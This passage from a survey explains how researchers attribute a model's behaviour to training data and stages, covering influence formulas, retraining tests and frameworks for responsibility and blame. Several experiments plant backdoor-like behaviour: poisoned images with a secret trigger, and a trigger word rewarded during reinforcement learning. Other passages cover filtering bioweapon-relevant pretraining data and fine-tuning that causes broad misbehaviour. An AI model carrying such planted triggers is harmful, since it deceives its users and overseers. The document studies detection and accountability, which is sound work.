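In 2019, Satoshi Hara and colleagues had already derived a formula that follows a change through the later steps. If z had been missing from step s of a run with T steps, the final loss on z′ would differ by about

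$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(\theta_T,z')^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$$

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a change as it is, and H_t is the Hessian for the batch at step t. Each factor in the product describes what one later step does to a small change. In the one-parameter example, every factor is 0.8.

An exact calculation requires the parameters at every step. Bae and colleagues avoid this requirement with SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the distributions of gradients and Hessians as constant within each. Their experiments used six checkpoints. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages. In the main test, they drew 100 random subsets of the data, retrained at least five times on each, and checked whether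 the summed scores of the examples in each subset ranked the subsets in the same order as the retraining results. This takes at least 500 training runs, so such tests are practical only with small models.

The method of Wang and colleagues, DVEmb, makes the formula reusable. Everything in it except the gradient on z′ is the same for all test questions, so they store that part as a vector for each training example. They compute the vectors backwards from the end of training, with an approximation that builds the Hessian from gradients:

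$$d_s(z)=\eta_s\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)-\eta_s\sum_{t>s}\sum_{u\in B_t}\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_t,u)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)\big)\,d_t(u)$$

The second term subtracts something for every later example u whose gradient resembles that of z. An early text about quantum computing therefore loses influence if many similar texts follow, but keeps it if few do. (Both this formula and the previous one assume that a step adds up the gradients in its batch instead of averaging them.)

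When Wang and colleagues applied DVEmb to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, average influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. They checked this by selecting better training batches during only part of a run. Selecting in the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of selecting throughout. Selecting in the early and late periods, which together made up less than half of training, gave about as much benefit as selecting throughout. These results are better evidence than the influence curve alone because they come from changing the data, and they show that late data matter as well as early data.

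### A mismatch with real optimisers

These formulas describe plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which also uses momentum and scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Removing an example changes that scaling too. Deng, Hu and colleagues (*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, 2026) derived a version that accounts for this change. They then removed examples from single steps, reran the rest of training, and compared the ranking of the true effects with that of the estimates.

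| Model and data | Learning rate | Correlation, assuming plain gradient descent | Correlation, accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helps everywhere, but at high learning rates even the corrected ranking is poor. The remaining error comes mainly from treating the effect of each step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the steps that follow an example, so the estimates were nearly perfect for examples seen just before the end of training. Deng and colleagues also showed how to estimate the error for each example without retraining. In small networks, these estimates correlated at 0.83 to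 0.89 with the true error, so a user could tell which scores to distrust.

### The effect of a whole stage

Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of a stage, such as pretraining or a round of fine-tuning. In their counterfactual run, the parameters and the momentum stay as they are during every step of the stage, and all other steps proceed as usual. The effect of stage S on the behaviour γ for an input x is

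$$\tau_S=\gamma(x,\theta_K)-\gamma\big(x,\theta_K^{\,\text{without }S}\big)$$

where K is the number of steps in the whole run. They use the log-likelihood of the correct answer as γ, so a positive effect means that the stage helped.

The calculation starts with a single step t. Training has a state with two parts, the parameters θ and the running total of gradients v:

$$v_{k+1}=\mu v_k+G_k+\lambda\theta_k,\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta_kv_{k+1}$$

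Here G_k is the batch gradient, μ sets how much of the old total remains, and λ is the strength of weight decay. If step t had not happened, both parts would have kept their old values. The difference it made immediately afterwards is therefore known exactly:

$$w_{t+1}=\begin{pmatrix}-\eta_tv_{t+1}\\ v_{t+1}-v_t\end{pmatrix}$$

Each later step k changes this difference. To first order, the change is a multiplication by the propagator matrix

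$$M_k=\begin{pmatrix}I-\eta_k(H_k+\lambda I)&-\eta_k\mu I\\ H_k+\lambda I&\mu I\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row gives the new difference in the parameters, and the bottom row gives the new difference in the running total. Suppose the one-parameter model starts at 0 with a target of 3, a learning rate of 0.1, μ = 0.5 and no weight decay. The first step makes a difference of (0.6, −6). The difference is (0.78, −1.8) after the second step and (0.71, 0.66) after the third. The effect on the parameter grows at first because momentum carries the first gradient into the second update.

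Multiplying by all the remaining propagators gives the difference at the end of training. Its parameter part, E_t, doesn't depend on the test question, so it can serve for any number of questions. A dot product turns it into an effect on behaviour, and a sum over the steps gives the estimate for the stage:

$$\hat\tau_t=\nabla\gamma(x,\theta_K)\cdot E_t,\qquad \hat\tau_S=\sum_{t\in S}\hat\tau_t$$

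In one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on 100 handwritten digits, none of them 4s, and inserted a single 4 at step 30. That step got the highest score for recognising 4s, a slightly negative score for 9s and a score near zero for 2s. The scores also depend on the training settings. When the learning rate fell to a tenth of its value partway through a run, the later steps received less credit, although the kind of data had not changed.

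### Comparison with retraining

To test the estimates, Zhang and colleagues retrained models without a given stage and compared the predicted and actual changes across test examples. On MNIST, the stages were an inserted digit, a group of mislabelled batches, and three periods with differently rotated images. The average correlation was 0.946, against 0.942 for a version of DVEmb adapted to stages. The gap was larger in most of the harder tests, which used photographs of faces (CelebA), online comments (CivilComments), and chest X-rays from three countries.

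| Data | Stage skipped | Stage-effect method | DVEmb |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| CelebA | 2 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| CelebA | 3 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| CivilComments | 1 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| CivilComments | 3 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays | 3 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

These correlations show that the method can usually identify which test examples a stage helped most. They would be just as high if every estimate for a stage were half the true value, so they are weak evidence about whether one stage contributed more than another.

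A network that learns to recognise blonde hair in CelebA may also learn to detect gender, because the two are spuriously correlated in the photographs. Zhang and colleagues divided training into ten stages and estimated how much each one helped the network predict gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, which makes the label about 11% less likely. Retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086. A comment classifier's reliance on mentions of religious identity also changed in the predicted directions.

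Skipping any fifth of training might weaken what a network learns about gender, so the first result would be more convincing if compared with a run that skipped two randomly chosen stages. The rise after skipping the lowest-scoring stage is harder to explain this way.

The method works less well when stages resemble one another. The researchers added poisoned images, which teach a network to respond to a secret trigger, to the training data of an image classifier. The scores clearly distinguished the poisoned batches when the poisoned images filled certain batches, but not when every batch contained some.

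### Why early stages are hard to attribute

Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on the error:

$$\text{error}\le\tfrac12\,c\,D^2\,e^{2\eta\Lambda R}$$

D is the total size of the updates in the stage, so updates twice as large allow four times the error. R is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Λ measures instability. One step at learning rate η can enlarge a difference between two runs by a factor of at most e^(ηΛ). The factor c grows with R and also depends on how quickly the curvature and the measured behaviour vary.

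If ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential factor is 7.4 with 1,000 steps to go and about 22,000 with 5,000 to go, so the bound is too loose to be useful for an early stage of a long run. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound. Late stages aren't always easy to estimate either, since the last X-ray stage had the lowest correlation of the three. Wang and colleagues proved that the error of their own type of estimate need not grow with the length of the run, but their proof requires lower learning rates for longer runs.

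The proof of the bound also covers only a variant of the published formula. The variant adds up the updates in a stage and then follows their sum through later training, whereas the published formula also follows each update through the rest of its own stage. In the example with ten steps towards 3 and five towards 1, without momentum, the variant gives exactly the true effect of 0.88. The published formula gives 0.26, because each term is calculated as if the other nine steps still happened and made up for most of the missing one. If the first stage lasts 20 steps, the true effect rises to 0.97 and the published formula's estimate falls to 0.06. The discrepancy is small for short stages, or when later steps hardly alter earlier changes, but it could distort a comparison between a long stage and a short one.

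The computation required is another obstacle. Recording the necessary information made training take three to six times as long for two image networks. For Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, it added only 10% to 20% to the training time, but those runs only fine-tuned a small set of added weights. The full propagator has twice as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so for larger models Zhang and colleagues suggest treating layers separately, which ignores interactions between them.

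### Influence that changes sign

The methods so far produce one number for the effect on the finished model. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues ask instead how the influence of one example on another changes during training. They use the Bayesian influence function,

$$\text{BIF}(z,\phi)=-\text{Cov}\big(\ell(w,z),\,\phi(w)\big)$$

where w ranges over random samples of parameter settings around a checkpoint, as in estimates of the LLC. If φ is the loss on another example, and settings that do well on z also tend to do well on that example, the covariance is positive and the influence negative. Giving z more weight would then lower the other loss, so a negative influence is helpful. The calculation needs no inverse Hessian and is possible at any checkpoint, though like the LLC it depends on the sampler's settings.

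Singular learning theory suggests why influence might peak or change sign at a transition. Near a Bayesian phase transition, the samples are divided between an old and a new solution, with shares π and 1 − π. The covariance of two losses is then the average covariance within each solution plus

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_1\Delta_2$$

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in each example's average loss between the two solutions. Suppose the new solution lowers one loss by 0.6 and the other by 0.4, and the covariance within each solution is −0.02.

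| Share of samples in the new solution | Covariance | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.018 | Harmful |
| 10% | +0.002 | Slightly helpful |
| 50% | +0.040 | Helpful, at its peak |
| 99% | −0.018 | Harmful |

The peak is highest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. The sign can also change permanently if the covariance within the new solution differs from the covariance within the old one.

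Because this argument concerns Bayesian learning, Lee and colleagues tested it on a linear network trained in the usual way on eight living things and their properties. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" improved its predictions for "sparrow" and worsened those for "pine". Once it began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" worsened its predictions for "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern over time. The researchers had chosen the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining, so this similarity is weak evidence for the sampler, but the retraining results do show that influence changes sign.

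They also removed "dog" for windows of only 100 epochs at different points in training. The effect on "cat" was strongest in the windows where the measured influence peaked. Removing "dog" around epoch 3,000 slowed the learning of "cat", but removing it around epoch 6,000 helped. The effect on "sparrow" peaked earlier, since "sparrow" shares only the broader category with "dog". The researchers measured these effects during each window, so the experiment shows when an example matters for learning, not how it affects the finished model.

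In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, Lee and colleagues grouped tokens by their role in the text. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets improved predictions of closing brackets, and vice versa, but the effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern started to grow at about step 128, strengthened for about 30,000 steps and then declined. In a separate run with more closely spaced checkpoints, this influence rose sharply as induction heads formed. The heads' scores started to rise slightly earlier, so the rise in influence gave no advance warning of their formation.

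In a final experiment, the researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters several times, giving repeated patterns four times their usual weight for 500 steps at a different point in each run. Without this change, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000, but extra weight within the first 1,500 steps delayed them or prevented them from forming properly. All the runs had the same initial parameters and data order, which isolates the effect of timing but leaves open how much the best time would vary if these were different.

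### When influences cancel

If a training example helps at one stage and hurts at another, adding up its effects over the whole run can hide both. For instance, if training on it lowers the loss on a test question by 0.30 early on and raises it by 0.28 later, the net reduction is only 0.02 and the example looks irrelevant. Lee and colleagues raise this as a possible problem for TracIn, SOURCE and similar methods, though they don't measure how often it happens.

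The total is misleading about how an ability formed, though it may still be the right measure of how the finished model would differ. TracIn lets researchers inspect each checkpoint's contribution before adding them up. But each contribution is the effect of a single step, and a large early effect may have faded or grown by the end of training.

### Newer methods and how to judge them

Work in 2026 added new attribution methods. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model towards a piece of its own output and another away from it, then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the copies. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on any behaviour that varies smoothly with the parameters, not just the loss on a test example. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a software library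 for attribution in large language models. But the largest model that Deng and colleagues checked against retraining had only about 1 billion parameters.

Researchers also evaluate these methods in different ways. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes tests that retrain models on random subsets of the data from tests that check whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. The second kind takes much less computation but doesn't establish a causal effect. If a thousand documents state the same fact, a method may correctly find one of them even though removing it would change nothing.

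A method that scores well on either test may not predict the effects of practical changes to the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the results of reweighting or filtering. It compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same influential examples. These are three different counterfactuals, so a single score can't be expected to predict the results of all of them.

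*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about the data. Committing to a counterfactual and a method before seeing the scores would make this harder.

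## Why descriptions of learning have not become assignments of credit or blame

Zhang and colleagues point out that few studies of how networks learn use the existing methods for attributing a model's behaviour to its training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* is one exception. It tries to link behaviour both to the data behind it and to the period when the data had their effect. Pietro Lesci and colleagues also used potential outcomes in 2024 to study memorisation. But most work on plateaus, grokking and features only describes what changed and when, and several obstacles make it hard to assign credit or blame from such a description.

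### General laws and particular models

One obstacle is that researchers often want something other than assignments of credit or blame. Simon and colleagues expect a theory they call learning mechanics, modelled on the branches of physics that explain motion. It would start from the equations of training and predict coarse statistics, such as the loss or the sharpness, for the average case. They accept that it will leave out detail, as a useful map does.

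Blame concerns one particular model. The ten Pythia runs at each size had similar average scores but often gave different answers to the same question. A law that predicts the average score can't explain why one run gets a question wrong when the other nine get it right.

General laws can still help with particular cases. Engineers use the laws of motion to reconstruct a car crash, if someone measured the skid marks. Simon and colleagues also want their theory to guide dataset design and support safety work, and they argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate. They point out that theory has already produced an attribution method, TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues based on the neural tangent kernel. So the difference in aims explains why few people have tried to assign credit, but it doesn't make the task harder.

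### When an ability appears and what caused it

The stage in which an ability appears may only have completed what earlier ones began, as with the weaker pattern in the linear network.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines this problem for cognitive biases, which are choices that depart from rational decision-making. Models show stronger biases after instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on instructions and good responses. Instruction tuning may have created these biases or only revealed ones that were already there. To find out, the researchers swapped instruction datasets between models with different pretraining. If the biases came from pretraining, each model should keep its own pattern whichever dataset it received, rather than resemble other models tuned on the same data. The researchers conclude that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning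 modifies them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) intervened on pretraining itself, which takes far more computation. They trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general text and then 50 billion tokens of more specialised material. One model received the unfiltered data. For the other two, they removed documents that might teach knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

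Their filter flagged any text containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 biology documents. The strict version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the general text and 9.4% of the specialised material. The milder version filtered the general text in the same way, but it used a classifier to restore flagged specialised documents that looked harmless, so only 5.0% of the specialised material was removed.

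The filtered models scored at chance on questions about these topics when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their unrelated abilities did not measurably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000. This suggests they had never learned the material, since a model with a suppressed ability would have recovered it quickly.

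The experiment is strong evidence that the removed text causes the knowledge, and it is a counterexample to the complaint that research on training only observes. But it links the knowledge only to a broad category of text. The researchers deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, so the results don't show which documents mattered. The results also don't separate the effects of the two stages of training, because both filtered models had the same strict filter in the first stage.

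### Stages that need or duplicate each other

Even perfect experiments don't settle how to divide the credit when stages depend on each other. Here is an invented example with two stages:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0 |
| Pretraining only | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Leaving out pretraining lowers accuracy by 0.9, and leaving out fine-tuning lowers it by 0.8. Both numbers are correct, but they can't be shares of the credit because they add up to 1.7, almost twice the accuracy to be explained.

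The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does give shares that add up to the total. It averages each stage's contribution over every possible order of adding the stages. Pretraining contributes 0.1 if it is added first and 0.9 if it is added second, so its share is 0.5. Fine-tuning contributes 0 if it is added first and 0.8 if it is added second, so its share is 0.4.

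These shares depend on how we divide training into stages. Suppose we count the two halves of pretraining separately, and the model learns nothing useful unless it has both. Each half then gets about 0.32 and fine-tuning gets 0.27. Pretraining's total share rises from 0.5 to 0.63, although the model hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of stages affects what their scores mean.

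Real training stages interact in similar ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the OctoThinker study, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved reasoning in Qwen models but failed on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to midtraining, since the Qwen models had been trained on much more text with worked reasoning and already corrected some of their own mistakes. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments on pretraining, midtraining and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning extended reasoning to a new context only if pretraining had included at least a little data from that context. With the same total compute, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems.

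Stages can also duplicate each other. The one-parameter model moves a fifth of the way to its target at every step. If it trains in two stages of 20 steps, both with a target of 3, it ends at almost exactly 3. Skipping either stage leaves it at 2.97, a difference of only 0.03, but skipping both leaves it at 0. If the target stands for a bias, an auditor who tests one stage at a time will conclude that neither matters.

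First-order scores that add up the effects of single steps can't represent this, because they always score two stages together as the sum of their separate scores. Here the separate effects add up to about 0.07, but the joint effect is 3. Duplication can also make removing data backfire. Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues found in 2025 that deleting some people's personal information from the training data can make a model memorise more of the information that remains.

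An experimenter can measure interactions between stages by training a model with every combination of them. Three stages require eight combinations, which is feasible for small models, but ten require 1,024. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending their estimates beyond first order, which could capture some interactions without retraining. With either approach, someone would still have to choose a rule for dividing credit or blame among the stages.

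### Testing attribution on a known cause

Attribution methods also need tests in which the right answer is known. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) created one, BehaviorTrace, by planting a behaviour during reinforcement learning. The answers a model generates during this training are called rollouts. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to respond to the invented word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT".

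Ten ordinary training examples first gave the model a weak association between the two words. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". In an earlier, very similar set-up, Nautiyal retrained the model without the boosted rollouts, and the behaviour became 15 to 35 percentage points less common. Leaving out the same number of other rollouts had no effect. The boosted rollouts were therefore a cause of the behaviour, and a good attribution method should identify them.

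For each method, the table shows the percentage of its highest-ranked rollouts that had received the bonus. The methods in the first row search for gradients that resemble that of the planted behaviour. The ranking in the second row uses only the size of each step's gradient, with no information about the behaviour.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 40.4 | 39.2 | 42.1 |
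| Gradient size alone | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Chance | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

Without the second row, the targeted methods would appear to succeed. Gradient size works because this form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt, and a group whose answers all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the gradient. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps that contained it had larger gradients. Among the early steps alone, no method did much better than chance, partly because every rollout in a step received the same score.

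Nautiyal also used one of the targeted methods to score individual rollouts. After a correction for fluency, which can be mistaken for the behaviour, the three runs scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. When the second model generated a new set of answers, its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A researcher with only one run, or one set of answers, could have reported either success or failure.

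BehaviorTrace tests only one model, one training algorithm and one nonsense word. It leaves out methods that follow an example's effect through all later steps, some of which agreed well with retraining in small supervised networks. It doesn't show that attribution is hopeless in reinforcement learning. In all three runs, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens themselves pointed in the direction of the behaviour, so scoring short passages may work better than scoring whole answers. But the experiment gives good reason to distrust any attribution result that hasn't been compared with a crude baseline and repeated over several runs.

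### Missing records

Nautiyal's logs contained only hashes of the rollouts, which are short codes computed from the text, so the analysis of individual answers had to use newly generated ones. Incomplete records are common. The method of Zhang and colleagues needs a record of the parameters' path, the settings, and the optimiser's state, such as its running total of past gradients, but developers seldom publish optimiser states or the order of the data.

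Storing the full training state at every step is impractical for a large model. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, so at four bytes per number the full state of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 84 gigabytes. Saving it at each of 100,000 steps would require 8.4 million gigabytes. A developer can instead save occasional states along with the data order and recompute the steps in between, which takes less storage but more computation. Zhang and colleagues mention reconstructing the path from major checkpoints as a possible approximation.

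Some questions take far less work to answer. An auditor can find the effect of the last stage by comparing the model before and after it. Finding the effect of an earlier stage requires rerunning everything that came later from a different starting point. This is practical if the later stages are short, as in the experiment that swapped instruction datasets. Testing a change early in pretraining takes the most computation, and training is also most sensitive to small disturbances at that point.

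### From causal effect to blame

Zhang and colleagues call the causal effect of a stage its accountability, but they present their method as a diagnostic tool, in which a high score identifies a stage worth inspecting. Blaming someone for the result requires more than a high score. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) distinguishes causation, responsibility and blame, and defines each separately.

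They define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch sides first, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. Something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

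This handles the case where two stages each teach the same bias. Removing either stage alone changes nothing, but each would make the difference if the other were absent, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares this approach with a test by the legal scholar Richard Wright, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Both stages also count as causes under Wright's test.

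Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses Shapley values instead, which divide responsibility among the participants. Suppose that either of two pretraining datasets is enough to plant a bias, and that fine-tuning then brings it out. The measures give three different pictures:

| Measure | Dataset A | Dataset B | Fine-tuning |
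|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The order of events also matters. In an example Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's throw is not a cause, even though his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, if pretraining has already taught a model a bias, the error that would drive further learning is gone, and fine-tuning on equally biased data may add almost nothing. Pretraining is then the cause, even though the model would have ended up just as biased without it. Distinguishing this case from one in which both stages strengthened the bias requires knowing what happened during each stage, so a description of training is part of the evidence for responsibility here.

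Blame also depends on what the agent believed before acting. Chockler and Halpern define it as the expected degree of responsibility given those beliefs. Suppose one company pretrains a model, another fine-tunes it, and both datasets turn out to teach the same bias. If the two stages are treated as equal causes, each company's action has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Suppose the first company thought there was a 20% chance that its own data would teach the bias and a 50% chance that the second company's data would. The first company's degree of responsibility would be 1 if only its data taught the bias and 1/2 if both companies' data did, so it would average 0.75 across the cases where its data taught the bias. Its degree of blame would be 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. If the second company thought there was a 90% chance that its own data would teach the bias and a 50% chance that the first company's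 would, its degree of blame would be 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68.

Blame may depend more on what a company should have known than on what it knew. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have checked, because the danger was well documented. If a standard test would have revealed the bias in the first company's data, the company's degree of blame rises from 0.15 to 0.75. No calculation from gradients can determine which tests a careful developer should run. The definitions also leave out intentions and alternative actions, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgement.

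The law can settle some questions of responsibility by assigning duties. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them and to publish a summary of the training data. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Compute is a rough guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, since fine-tuning on a small dataset of insecure code can make a model misbehave in many situations. Neither the Act nor the guidelines prescribe a method for tracing a fault to a stage of training.

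### Obstacles of practice and of principle

Much of what is missing is practical work that needs no new theory. Developers could keep optimiser states at the boundaries between stages, record the order of the data, and train small models with and without each stage. Researchers could plant more kinds of behaviour in models and compare attribution methods with simple baselines. For pretraining at the largest scale, this work may remain too expensive.

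Instability early in training is harder to classify. With enough computation, researchers could precisely measure the average effect of an early stage. But if changing a single weight would change that stage's effect in a particular run, the effect in that run is a poor basis for blaming anyone.

When two stages of training are both necessary for an effect, or each sufficient, people could know the result of every possible retraining and still disagree about how much of the effect to attribute to each stage. Blame also depends on what the people involved could have known and what they owed to others. Auditors and courts deal with such questions in other fields by agreeing on rules, and they could do the same for AI models, but research on learning dynamics can only supply the facts to which those rules apply.
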